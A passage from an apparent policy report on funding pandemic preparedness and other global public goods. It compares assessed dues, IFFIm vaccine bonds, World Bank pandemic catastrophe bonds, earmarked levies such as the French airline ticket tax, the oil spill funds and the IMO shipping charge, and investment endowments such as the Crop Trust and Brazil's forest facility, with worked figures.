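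The United States left WHO but remains in the Montreal Protocol and took part in its 2026 budget negotiations. Both calculate dues on a similar scale, so the calculation method can't explain the difference. Leaving the Protocol would disrupt the chemical trade and hurt American companies that sell substitutes for the restricted chemicals. A country that leaves WHO loses influence and information that matter a great deal in an outbreak, but no identifiable company loses customers. Assessments are probably a secure source of funding only to the extent that countries are likely to remain members.

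### Turning pledges into vaccine bonds

The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) commits governments in a different way. It raises money for Gavi by borrowing against promises of future aid. The process has four steps:

1. Pledge: a government signs a legally binding agreement to pay a set amount each year, often for 20 years.
2. Bond sale: IFFIm sells bonds to investors, who lend it money on the strength of those agreements.
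3. Spending: IFFIm gives the proceeds to Gavi, which spends them on vaccines and health systems.
4. Repayment: as the governments' yearly payments arrive, IFFIm uses them to repay the investors with interest.

IFFIm (2024) summarises this as converting long-term pledges into "immediately available cash resources".

Suppose governments promise $100 million a year for 20 years, a total of $2 billion. Money that arrives later is worth less today because a borrower has to pay interest in the meantime. At 4 percent, the payment due in one year is worth $96.2 million now and the payment due in year 20 only $45.6 million. All 20 together are worth about $1.36 billion, which is the most the facility could borrow and still repay in full.

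| Year | Debt at start | Interest at 4% | Payment from governments | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,359 million | $54 million | $100 million | $1,313 million |
| 2 | $1,313 million | $53 million | $100 million | $1,266 million |
| 10 | $876 million | $35 million | $100 million | $811 million |
| 20 | $96 million | $4 million | $100 million | $0 |

The governments pay $2 billion for $1.36 billion of vaccines, and the other $640 million is interest. This is worthwhile if vaccinating children now does enough more good than vaccinating other children in ten years to justify the interest. It often does, because the first group would otherwise be unprotected and could spread the disease. At 2 percent interest, the same pledges would fund $1.64 billion of vaccines, and at 6 percent, $1.15 billion.

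Interest would also reduce the $50–100 billion that Radin and Eleftheriades wanted for pandemic emergencies. Borrowing at 4 percent against ten years of contributions would raise only about $41–81 billion, and the facility would then have no new income for a decade.

IFFIm has sold more than $10 billion of bonds since 2006, according to GlobalCapital's *IFFIm begins review of its future as Lay hands reins to Baker*. Its first issue, for $1 billion, cost about 5 percent a year, roughly 0.3 percentage points more than the US government paid at the time. In 2019 it used a Norwegian pledge to raise money for CEPI, so the method can pay for preparedness as well as routine vaccination.

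Investors accept low interest because they expect governments to pay what they pledged. The World Bank's *IFFIm Q3 CY25 Quarterly Report* (2025) lists IFFIm's credit ratings as AA from S&P, Aa1 from Moody's and AA- from Fitch. S&P and Fitch give the same ratings to the United Kingdom, IFFIm's largest donor. Moody's rates IFFIm two steps higher than the United Kingdom, perhaps because Norway and the Netherlands, which have the top rating, back part of the debt. A large donor's financial trouble can still raise the cost of vaccines. S&P removed IFFIm's top rating in 2012 after doing the same to France.

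No donor is known to have defaulted on a pledge. IFFIm also borrows less than its pledges are worth, which protects investors if a payment is late or smaller than expected. The agreements allow donors to pay less when recipient countries fall far behind on debts to the International Monetary Fund.

In a 2011 independent evaluation, the consultancy HLSP judged IFFIm good value because it had borrowed cheaply and given Gavi money sooner. It is harder to establish how many lives the borrowing itself saved. GlobalCapital reports Gavi's estimate that its vaccines have saved 20.6 million lives, but that figure covers all of Gavi's work. To isolate the bonds' effect, an evaluator would have to estimate which children would have missed a vaccine or received it later without them.

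Each yearly payment still comes from a national budget, usually the aid budget, and the bonds affect only when Gavi receives the money. A European ruling in 2005 allowed governments to record the cost as they paid it instead of counting IFFIm's borrowing as their own debt. This made the scheme attractive to finance ministries, but also made it easier for ministers to promise money that their successors would have to pay.

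Later taxpayers therefore pay for vaccines that an earlier government chose. That is reasonable where the benefit lasts, as it would from eradicating a disease or developing a new vaccine. It is harder to defend for a surveillance network, whose staff must be paid every year. If a fund spends 20 years of pledges in the first five, the network needs new donors in year six while the old ones are still paying off the bonds.

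### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility used catastrophe bonds. Unlike IFFIm's investors, who expect to be repaid, investors in a catastrophe bond agree to lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. In return, they earn more interest than an ordinary bond pays.

The Bank created the facility after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, when international money had arrived late. In 2017 it sold $320 million of three-year bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts with investors. Japan and Germany paid most of the premiums. The bonds came in two classes:

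| | Lower-risk bonds | Higher-risk bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $225 million | $95 million |
| Diseases covered | Pandemic influenza and coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases |
| Extra interest per year | About 6.5 percentage points | About 11 percentage points |
| Loss to investors in 2020 | One-sixth | Everything |

The investors paid only if an outbreak met several conditions. At least 12 weeks had to have passed since it began, the deaths had to reach a set minimum, including at least 20 in a second country, and the number of cases still had to be growing. An independent modelling company checked the figures.

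These conditions excluded an epidemic that the facility seemed designed for. Ebola killed nearly 2,300 people in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because they required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. The facility provided about $60 million from a separate cash reserve, which had no such triggers. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemic risk at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds would pay too late to stop an outbreak and that the money should go to preparedness.

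COVID-19 proved her right about the timing. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but the modelling company did not confirm that all the conditions had been met until April, when the virus had already killed more than 100,000 people. The facility then paid $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, to 64 of the world's poorest countries, or about $3 million each.

The insurance worked quite well financially for the donors. The extra interest on the bonds came to about $25 million a year, or $75 million over three years, and the bondholders lost $132.5 million. Holders of the lower-risk class roughly broke even, earning about $44 million in extra interest and losing $37.5 million. But the donors were lucky, because if the pandemic had come a year later, they would have paid the premiums and received nothing from the bonds.

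A more basic problem is that investors want a trigger that nobody can dispute or manipulate, such as a count of confirmed deaths, while a health ministry needs money earlier, when there are a dozen suspicious cases of unknown cause. A looser trigger would pay sooner, but investors would demand more interest because they would lose money more often. Hurricanes are much easier to insure, since instruments can measure a storm's path and air pressure within hours. Jamaica received the full $150 million from its own catastrophe bond after Hurricane Melissa in 2025.

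Poor testing makes the problem worse. A country with few laboratories confirms fewer deaths, so the trigger is met most slowly where help is most urgent. Proposed catastrophe bonds for AI disasters would need a trigger that avoids both delay and dispute.

The bonds expired in July 2020. The World Bank had considered a second version but abandoned it, and the facility closed in 2021. No other pandemic bond has replaced them. Several emergency funding arrangements now cover parts of the same need: the World Bank's emergency lending, the Pandemic Fund's rules for redirecting grants, and Gavi's First Response Fund, which can spend money before a death count is available. Officials can release this money based on the evidence they have, as the Pandemic Fund's board did for Ebola in 2026, although politics can delay their decisions.

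### How easily governments can stop the money

The three questions about revenue give different answers for each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money? | How fast? | At what cost to them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund | All parties together can cut the total, and any member can fail to pay | Every three years for the total, at once for a single payment | Little for paying late, much more for leaving the treaty |
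| WHO dues | Any member, by leaving or not paying | A year's notice for the United States, at once for non-payment | Loss of influence, and possibly of voting rights after long arrears |
| IFFIm | A donor that breaks its signed pledge | At the next payment | Breach of contract and damage to its reputation as a borrower |
| Pandemic bonds | No government during the term, but donors can refuse to renew | When the bonds expire | Almost nothing |

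The pandemic bonds were the most secure funding while they lasted. Investors had paid in 2017, and no finance minister could take the money back during a budget crisis. Health ministries could not use it either until the triggers were met, so protecting the money from politicians also made it less flexible. The protection ended after three years, as it does in a replenishment.

IFFIm's pledges are the strongest of the commitments that last for decades. Stopping an ordinary grant disappoints a charity or a UN agency, but defaulting on an IFFIm pledge also alarms investors who may hold the government's own bonds. This discourages governments from breaking pledges they have already signed, but a new pledge needs the same political decision as any other aid. Gavi is short of money for 2026 to 2030, and IFFIm has begun a review of its own future.

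## Levies and payments by industry

Governments pay WHO's dues, the ozone fund's assessments and IFFIm's pledges out of revenue they have already collected. An earmarked levy is charged when, for example, a passenger buys a ticket, a refinery unloads a tanker or a ship burns fuel. The proceeds are reserved for a set purpose, so ideally ministers don't have to find the money in the next budget.

### Base, rate and collection

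Three numbers determine what a levy brings in:

yield = base × rate × share actually collected

A levy's base is the amount of activity it covers, and its rate is the charge on each unit. Airlines carry about 5 billion passengers a year. If every country charged $2 per passenger and passed on all the money, a fund would receive $10 billion a year, as much as the G20's panel wanted annually for a new health fund. If countries with a tenth of the passengers took part and their treasuries kept half the proceeds, the fund would receive $500 million a year at the same rate.

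The share of the money that reaches the fund depends largely on whether the charge is compulsory and who collects it. A compulsory charge applies to everyone who carries on the activity, not only to the companies that agree to pay. Governments can keep some of the money if they collect it themselves instead of having payers send it directly to the fund.

### The airline ticket charge

France introduced a charge on airline tickets in 2006 to help pay for Unitaid, which brings new drugs and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria to poorer countries. The charge was €1 on an economy ticket and €40 on a business class ticket, according to Unitaid. Airlines add it to the fare and report it to the national authorities. Such charges have raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $125 million a year.

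An airline ticket levy is cheap and simple to administer, but few countries use one. Unitaid lists ten that have contributed this way at some point: France, South Korea, Chile and seven African countries. No treaty obliges countries to join. According to the Leading Group's *Airline ticket levy information sheet* (2023), Brazil pays a sum from its ordinary budget based on what a ticket charge would have raised, and Norway gives part of a carbon tax. Brazil's payment is not a true levy, since ministers still have to find the money every year.

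A French parliamentary report of 2011 found that the original charge had no adverse effect on air traffic or jobs, though a charge of €1 was unlikely to have one. But when France raised the rate on an economy ticket within Europe from €2.63 to €7.40 in 2025, Air France called the increase irresponsible and Ryanair threatened to suspend flights, according to Protothema's *France* (2025). The government defended the increase on ecological and fiscal grounds.

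The increase in France's ticket tax was a fiscal measure. For years, French law had let at most €210 million of the tax go to the development solidarity fund, which finances Unitaid, so a higher rate did not increase funding for global health. The 2025 budget law raised the rate and ended the direct transfer, and the fund now has an ordinary budget line that parliament votes on each year. Only months earlier, President Macron had reconfirmed his support for the model, which Unitaid (2024) described as a "predictable and robust source of revenue".

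Passengers still pay the solidarity rate (French Ministry for Ecological Transition, *Instructions for drawing up the "solidarity rate" declaration*, 2026). The tax has survived and grown, but it is no longer legally tied to the fund. Any levy that passes through a national treasury risks being diverted in this way, and here it happened in the country that did most to promote the idea.

### A share of carbon credits

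The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, received money from a levy that did not pass through national treasuries. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, rich countries could meet part of their targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide. The treaty's administrators kept 2 percent of most projects' credits for the Adaptation Fund, and the World Bank sold them for the fund.

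Collection was almost automatic, because a project could not receive its credits without giving up the 2 percent. But the fund's income depended on the price of credits, which fell from more than €20 in 2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012, after supply had grown quickly and the European Union, the main market, had restricted which credits its companies could use. A project that earned a million credits gave the fund 20,000 of them, worth €400,000 at €20 each and €10,000 at 50 cents each.

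Credit sales brought in roughly $200 million in total. The Adaptation Fund now relies mainly on appeals to governments, and has repeatedly missed its target of $300 million a year. A fixed charge of 40 cents a credit would not have fallen with credit prices, but few developers would have paid it to issue a credit worth 50 cents. The Paris Agreement's new credit market sets aside 5 percent of credits for the fund instead of 2 percent, but the fund will still lose income if credit prices fall.

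### Oil companies and tanker spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds calculate their levy rate from the amount they need to raise. When a tanker spills oil in a member state, the shipowner's insurer pays up to a limit, and the main fund covers further claims until total compensation reaches about $280 million. A supplementary fund pays claims above that amount for states that have joined it.

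Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year must contribute. The process has four steps:

1. Reporting: each member government tells the secretariat which companies received oil and how much.
2. Budget: the member states decide how much the fund needs for claims and administration.
3. Rate: the secretariat divides that sum by the total tonnage.
4. Invoice: it bills each company directly.

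If companies received a total of 1.5 billion tonnes of oil and the fund needed £30 million, the rate would be 2 pence a tonne, and a refinery that took in 10 million tonnes would owe £200,000. In a year with few claims, companies can owe almost nothing. Since 1978 the funds have paid more than £700 million in compensation.

The funds are weakest at the first step, which relies on governments to send reports. A government that sends none shields its companies from the levy, and some have failed to report for years. The funds have responded by withholding compensation from public authorities in those states until the reports arrive. This gives governments a reason to comply, but only a weak one if they do not expect a spill.

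Billing companies after the event suits compensation, because nobody knows the next year's costs in advance. It would work poorly for disease surveillance, because laboratories need money before an outbreak, when there would be no recent disaster to justify the charge to companies.

### Influenza viruses in exchange for money

Drug companies already pay for some pandemic preparedness under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collect influenza virus samples from around the world, and vaccine makers depend on them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led governments to adopt the framework in 2011.

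Makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use the network are supposed to pay a total of $28 million a year, which was half of the network's running costs. Each company's share depends on its sales. About 70 percent of the money for countries goes to preparedness and the rest to a reserve for pandemic response, so surveillance does not have to compete for money with the response to an ongoing emergency. Companies that receive samples also sign contracts with WHO, under which a vaccine maker might promise 10 percent of its production in a pandemic.

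This is the closest existing model for an industry levy to fund preparedness. Even if every company paid in full, the $28 million would be less than 0.3 percent of $10 billion. The sum would have to be around $40 million today to match its 2011 purchasing power.

The framework is not a treaty, so WHO's main leverage over the companies is their need for the samples. That leverage is weakening because a manufacturer can now download a virus's genetic sequence from a database and begin work on a vaccine without receiving the virus or signing a contract.

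### The Cali Fund

Governments launched the Cali Fund in February 2025 under the UN's biodiversity treaty to collect payments for the use of genetic sequences. Companies in industries such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding use sequences from plants, animals and microbes that scientists have stored in public databases. Larger companies that benefit from these sequences should pay either 1 percent of their profit or 0.1 percent of their revenue. The money goes to conservation, and at least half is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

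The two rates produce the same bill when profit is 10 percent of revenue. A drug company with $10 billion in sales and $2 billion in profit would owe $20 million under the profit rule and $10 million under the revenue rule, so it would choose the revenue rule. A seed company with the same sales but $300 million in profit would choose the profit rule and pay $3 million.

Supporters hoped for as much as $1 billion a year. The first payment, in November 2025, was $1,000. The governments had written that companies "should" contribute, which creates no legal obligation, and a company that refuses can keep using the databases for free. Paying also puts a company at a disadvantage against rivals that don't. Firms can therefore free ride on one another, the same problem that weakens agreements between countries. National laws could make the charge compulsory, but the first government to pass one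 would worry about driving laboratories abroad.

### The shipping charge

The largest levy that governments have come close to adopting is a charge on greenhouse gases from ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a draft in April 2025. The draft covers ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce 85 percent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping, according to the IMO (2025).

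Each ship would have two targets for emissions per unit of energy used, and both would tighten over time. Williams and Sutton (2025) explain in *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization’s Net-Zero Framework* that emissions between the stricter and looser targets would cost $100 a tonne, and those above the looser target $380. A ship with 3,000 tonnes in the lower band and 1,000 in the upper would owe $680,000. Its owner could reduce the bill by switching fuel or buying surplus units from a cleaner ship. Payments for the remaining emissions would go directly to a new Net-Zero Fund.

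The charge applies only to emissions above a target, so it covers much less than the industry's total emissions. Transport & Environment's *Impact of the IMO's draft Net-Zero Framework* (2025) estimates that it would raise about $10 billion a year, with total emissions of 842 million tonnes in 2030. This averages only $12 per tonne of total emissions. A flat charge of $100 on every tonne could raise $40–60 billion, according to *From compromise to consequence*. Pacific island states had wanted a flat levy from the start.

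Collection should be reliable because inspectors already check foreign ships in port, and each ship would need a certificate covering its whole voyage, even if it had come from a country outside the scheme. Williams and Sutton expect some owners to run their dirtiest ships only between ports that do not take part, but think large container lines could not afford to. However, operators would report their own emissions, and governments have not yet decided how to verify the figures.

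Customers would pay much of the cost. When the European Union extended its carbon market to shipping in 2024, carriers passed on the full cost on nearly 90 percent of the more than 500 voyages in one analysis. On some long routes with little competition, the surcharge was two or three times the carriers' actual cost. Remote islands often depend on such routes, so they could pay more for imports long before they received any money from the Net-Zero Fund.

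Governments were due to adopt the rules in October 2025, and adoption required a two-thirds majority. The United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge. Saudi Arabia then called a vote to postpone the decision for a year and won it by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, Lloyd's List reported.

The year's delay has grown longer because the IMO, meeting in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026, did not reconvene the session that was to adopt the rules. Most countries still backed the main design, including the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead, and that several delegations argued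 the relevant treaty annex does not allow compulsory payments.

The meeting did approve an outline for a new, weaker text. It would let shipping companies invest in projects to cut emissions, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying the fund. *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (Carbon Brief, 2026) quotes a delegate as saying that small island states would then be "the last to benefit", since companies would choose the projects most likely to make money. This may be the most damaging change for the fund, because it could cut the share collected even if the rate stayed at $100.

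Negotiators will work on the new text in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest and that ships would have to comply from 2030. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that governments that lost might obstruct the detailed rules. Carbon Brief reported that Tonga had already objected, in a statement attached to the draft outline, that the paper was "simply delaying the major fights".

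### Why some levies collect their money

Four factors help explain the difference between the oil funds and the Cali Fund: a countable activity, a small number of payers, a benefit or licence that the payers want, and a treaty that backs the charge.

| Levy | Countable activity | Few payers | What payers get | Treaty behind the bill | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets | Yes | Yes, the airlines | Nothing | No, only national laws | Over $2.5 billion since 2006 |
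| Adaptation Fund | Yes | Yes | Credits they can sell | Yes | About $200 million from credits |
| Oil funds | Yes | Yes | Cover for spill claims | Yes | Over £700 million paid out |
| Influenza framework | Partly | Yes | Virus samples | No, but some contracts | Up to $28 million a year |
| Cali Fund | No | No | Nothing they lack already | Payment is voluntary | First payment of $1,000 |
| Shipping charge | Yes | Fairly few | A certificate to use ports | Not yet adopted | Nothing |

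The ticket charge shows that a levy can work without benefiting the payer if national tax law backs it. Airlines also only collect the money from passengers, who barely notice a euro. The Adaptation Fund had all four advantages and still lost most of its income, so these advantages protect the collection of a levy but not the value of what it collects.

The conditions that make a levy work once it exists can also make it harder to adopt. On paper, the shipping charge meets nearly all of these conditions, which may be part of the reason it has stalled. Governments could agree to the Cali Fund because no company had to pay. Inspectors could enforce the shipping charge in most of the world's ports, so it would reduce oil producers' sales, and they fought it for that reason.

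The oil funds avoided this difficulty because the industry that paid for them needed them. Tanker disasters had exposed it to large claims and public anger, and a shared scheme limited both. Pandemic preparedness has no comparable group of willing payers, although insurers, airlines and hotel chains lose heavily in a pandemic. Technology firms, another proposed target for a levy, are at least few and large, but no treaty obliges them to pay.

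### Campaigns for solidarity levies

Campaigners want to greatly expand the ticket charge. The Global Solidarity Levies Task Force, led by France, Kenya and Barbados, promotes charges on polluting or lightly taxed activities to pay for climate and development work. In June 2025 several countries, including France, Spain, Kenya and Barbados, formed a coalition to tax premium air travel. According to Euronews (2025), research for the task force estimated that worldwide levies could raise €41 billion a year from private jet fuel and nearly €37 billion from first- and business-class tickets. A wider levy on commercial jet fuel could bring the total to about €187 billion.

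The estimate of €41 billion from private jets looks far too high. Private jets emitted about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2023, from burning roughly 6 billion litres of fuel. Even if owners flew as much as before, governments would have to charge nearly €7 a litre to raise that sum, many times the usual price of jet fuel. Either the estimate covers much more than private jet fuel, or it assumes a rate that would greatly reduce private flying.

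The estimate for premium tickets is easier to believe, but it too assumes that every country takes part. If only countries with 5 percent of premium traffic joined, the revenue would fall to under €2 billion. That would still be many times what Unitaid has received in an average year, but it would have to be shared with climate projects, the coalition's main purpose.

Governments already know how to tax flights. IATA's *Specific taxes on the use of air transport* (2025), a survey by the airlines' trade association, covers 55 countries and finds taxes and charges that range from a few dollars to well over $200 a trip. It is harder to persuade finance ministries to give up the revenue. The French Treasury estimates that the price of flying from France covers only about 34 percent of the harm that flights do, which is a good reason to raise taxes on passengers, whatever the revenue is spent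 on. But a treasury can accept that reasoning and still keep the money, as France did.

Taxes on financial transactions have also funded development. France charges 0.4 percent on purchases of shares in its largest companies, and until 2025 part of the income went to the same development fund as the ticket tax. At that rate, €500 billion of taxable purchases would raise €2 billion. Investors cannot easily avoid the tax by trading in London, because it applies to shares in French companies wherever the buyer is. It does not cover derivatives, which let investors bet on a share's price without buying the share. A group of EU countries has been trying since 2013 to agree on a common version but has not adopted one.

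The levy campaign has also made little progress at climate summits. The task force urged countries to explore levies on polluting sectors at the UN summit in Turkey in November 2026, but the summit ended without an agreement, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Willing countries can still introduce national levies, which is how the original ticket charge began.

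### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It extends the influenza framework's bargain to other dangerous pathogens. Countries share samples and genetic sequences quickly, and companies that use them provide something in return. The text, which WHO published before the vote, includes "annual monetary contributions" from users of the system but no amount.

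The payment in kind is more definite. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would make 20 percent of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that share and offer the rest at affordable prices.

A share of production has an advantage over a charge on tickets because it grows in a pandemic, when ticket sales collapse. It also keeps its value when prices rise. But it may be hard to collect. A government with a vaccine factory on its territory can stop exports, as several did during COVID-19, and a contract between the company and WHO may not prevent this. Doses that arrive after an outbreak has spread also cannot fund the laboratories needed to detect it early.

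None of this is in force, because governments have not finished the annex that would set the rules. The term "participating manufacturer" is not yet defined, so the base, the rate and the share collected are undecided. According to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is complete, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications. In May 2026 the assembly extended the negotiations until May 2027.

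The main dispute is over when a company becomes legally obliged to pay. According to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), more than 80 countries proposed standard contracts in December 2025 that would make access to a pathogen conditional on enforceable obligations from the start. The European Union and other industrialised countries warned that requiring full contracts at the earliest stage of research could slow the work, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system.

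Both worries are reasonable. A university group that studies a virus has no product or income to pay from. But once a sequence is in an open database, it is hard to make a company sign an agreement to use it, a problem the Cali Fund has already faced. A workable rule might let researchers use the data at once and charge companies only when they sell a product, provided every user accepts that condition when registering. The African countries' proposal and the EU's both include binding terms for database users, but they differ on whether access should require registration.

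Developing countries have not softened their position. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the start of the September 2026 round stressed contracts. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the draft also includes a note about excluding influenza viruses from the new system. Excluding them would avoid charging companies twice, but it would leave the old framework's gap over genetic sequences unless governments close it separately.

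States have promised even less than companies. The agreement doesn't require any government to pay a set sum. Members asked the same negotiators to start work on a financing mechanism for preparedness, according to CIDRAP. Until it exists, poorer countries would have new surveillance and reporting duties but would still depend on the Pandemic Fund and similar bodies to help pay for them.

### How secure levies are

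Who can stop a levy depends mainly on whether it is set by national law or by treaty. One parliament can end or divert a national levy. Under the oil treaties, no single government can change the rate; it can only leave or fail to report. But a treaty levy is harder to create, because a determined minority can block it, while any willing country can pass a national law. A levy's income can also collapse because of market changes, as the Adaptation Fund's did without any government voting to abolish it.

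France cut the legal link between its ticket tax and the development fund in one annual budget, as fast as it could have cut a grant. This weakens the usual argument for levies, which is that repealing one takes longer than dropping a grant from the budget. That argument holds where the levy has its own statute or treaty, but not where an annual finance law can change the earmark.

The schemes differ most in what a contributor loses by stopping. A state that left the oil spill funds would lose cover for the next spill on its coast. When France stopped contributing, it kept the revenue and lost nothing that voters would notice. In the shipping talks, supporters of the charge faced a penalty from the country most opposed to it. A vaccine maker that refuses to contribute can lose access to WHO's virus samples, but this threat is weaker if the company can work from the genetic sequence, which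 is free online.

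## Endowments that live on investment returns

Donors to an endowment pay only once. The trustees invest the capital and spend only the returns, so later governments have no payment to cancel. France, by contrast, could take back the revenue from its ticket tax because the money came in each year and passed through the treasury.

The yearly budget is a simple product:

spending a year = capital × real return

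The real return is what the investments earn after inflation. At a real return of 4 percent, a $10 billion endowment supports $400 million of spending a year, somewhat less than the Pandemic Fund has awarded in an average year. Spending $10 billion a year, the amount the G20's panel wanted in 2021 for a new health fund, would require a $250 billion endowment, about twenty times what donors pledged to the Global Fund in its latest round.

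Markets do not pay a steady 4 percent, and trustees may be tempted to spend more than they earn. A $10 billion endowment could look like this after ten years, in constant prices:

| Yearly payout | Real return | Capital after ten years | Next year's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of capital | 4% | $10 billion | $400 million |
| 4% of capital | 0% | $6.6 billion | $266 million |
| Fixed $400 million | 0% | $6 billion | $400 million |
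| 6% of capital | 4% | $8.2 billion | $490 million |
| 6% of capital | 0% | $5.4 billion | $323 million |

A fixed budget protects laboratories during the decade of poor returns, but the remaining $6 billion earns only $240 million a year once returns recover. If the trustees keep spending $400 million a year, the fund runs out about 23 years later. Paying out a percentage of the fund each year never quite empties it, but the laboratories lose a third of their funding. With normal returns, a 6 percent payout provides more than a 4 percent payout for about twenty years and less every year after that.

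### Seed collections

The Global Crop Diversity Trust, or Crop Trust, has been building an international endowment since 2004 to support genebanks, which store seeds and other samples of crop varieties for plant breeders. The Crop Trust's *2025 Financial Statements* warn that even a brief gap in funding can put samples at risk of permanent loss. The cost is modest and much the same every year, so investment income is a good way to cover it.

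By the end of 2025 donors had given the Crop Trust's endowment $297 million, 96 percent of it from governments. It was worth $398 million after years of payouts, according to the Trust's *Finance and investment*. Its stated aim is to earn enough to conserve all major crops forever. It is still well short of that, since its 2025 payout of about $10 million covered a little under half of the organisation's spending. Grants for particular projects covered most of the rest.

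The board normally limits spending to 4 percent of the endowment's average value over the previous twelve quarters. Suppose a $400 million endowment lost 30 percent and stayed there. After a year, four of the twelve quarters would reflect the loss, so the limit would fall from $16 million to $14.4 million. It would reach $11.2 million only after three years, giving genebanks time to adjust. The board has also been cautious in good times, withdrawing 3.31 percent in 2025, when the investments returned 14.3 percent before inflation.

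New gifts have been far less steady than the payouts. The endowment received a record $37.7 million in 2024, and the Crop Trust's *Finance and investments* lists Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States among the donors. In 2025 the endowment received $57,000. The Crop Trust (2026) puts total contributions at $302.3 million by the end of June 2026, but the increase since December came from $5.5 million in gains on a loan.

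The German development bank KfW lent the Crop Trust €50 million on easy terms in 2017. The trust invested the money and kept what was left after repaying the loan.

### Borrowing to pay for forests

Brazil's Tropical Forest Forever Facility is meant to do the same on a vastly larger scale. It would pay up to 74 developing countries about $4 a year for each hectare of tropical forest they keep standing. Countries must hold deforestation below 0.5 percent a year and pass at least a fifth of the money to Indigenous peoples and local communities. As WRI, the World Resources Institute, explains, the original plan works as follows:

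1. Governments and foundations, the "sponsors", lend $25 billion for 40 years at about the interest rate on US government bonds.
2. An investment fund sells another $100 billion of bonds to private investors.
3. The fund invests the $125 billion in higher-yielding government and corporate bonds, many of them from emerging markets.
4. It pays its costs and its lenders, and the remaining $3–4 billion a year goes to forest countries.

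If the investments earn 7.5 percent and the fund pays out 4.7 percent in interest and costs, the margin of 2.8 percentage points on $125 billion leaves $3.5 billion for forest payments. If the investments earned one percentage point less, those payments would fall by $1.25 billion, or more than a third. Forest countries bear the first loss of income because the lenders would still receive their full interest.

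Sponsors bear the first loss of capital, so bondholders would lose money only after the sponsors' entire $25 billion had gone. If defaults wiped out a tenth of the portfolio, or $12.5 billion, sponsors would lose half their money and bondholders nothing. In Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025), Frederic Hache of the EU Green Finance Observatory, a think tank, objects that "sponsor capital protects private investors with taxpayer money". The economists Max Alexander Matthey and Aidan Hollis warn that a debt crisis in emerging markets could wipe out the sponsors' capital and stop the forest payments, possibly before they begin.

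Despite these drawbacks, borrowing greatly increases the fund's income. If sponsors gave the $25 billion outright to an ordinary endowment, it would yield $1 billion a year at 4 percent. Borrowing raises that to $3–4 billion, and the sponsors expect their money back. Whether this is worth the risk depends on what the money pays for. If payments stop for a year, a country can leave a forest standing more easily than a laboratory can keep its staff. A pandemic fund built this way would be especially fragile, because a severe pandemic could cause market losses that cut off its income.

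The facility, launched in November 2025, now has an interim charter and a board, according to BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026). The World Bank's *Tropical Forest Forever Facility* describes a separate investment company and a financial intermediary fund that will pay the countries. When fund managers and banks met the organisers in Rotterdam in May 2026, they asked how the structure would perform in stressed markets and emphasised that it needed a strong credit rating, according to the Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Inside the TFFF* (2026).

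Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that sponsors had promised $7.8 billion by 11 November 2026, up from $6.7 billion a year earlier. The organisers want $10 billion by the end of December and now present the plan as a $50 billion first stage. At the same margin, $50 billion would provide $1.4 billion a year, or about $1.40 a hectare if every eligible country took part.

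Norway's loan of up to $3 billion depends on the facility reaching the $10 billion. If the current total includes that loan in full, missing the deadline would reduce the total to $4.8 billion. EconoTimes' *Canada Commits Up to C$560 Million to Tropical Forest Facility* (2026) reports a further pledge in mid-November, spread over four years, which is too small to close the gap.

The Global Forest Coalition's *The Clock is Ticking for TFFF* (2026) rejects the model altogether because it relies on private investment and the debt of poorer countries.

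### Saving for later generations

The Crop Trust spends its returns every year. In 2021, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which is meant to reinvest nearly all of its returns. The fund's managers may wait decades or even centuries for an exceptional opportunity to protect humanity's future.

Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund lists $3.25 million invested. It is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million or after ten years. Until a major opportunity appears, it makes one grant a year, worth less than 1 percent of its assets, to keep its managers in practice. Its September 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

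In 2024 Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". Two years later it has $3.25 million, about a third of that. If this grew at 7 percent a year after inflation, with no new donations, it would take about 50 years to reach $100 million.

### The argument for waiting

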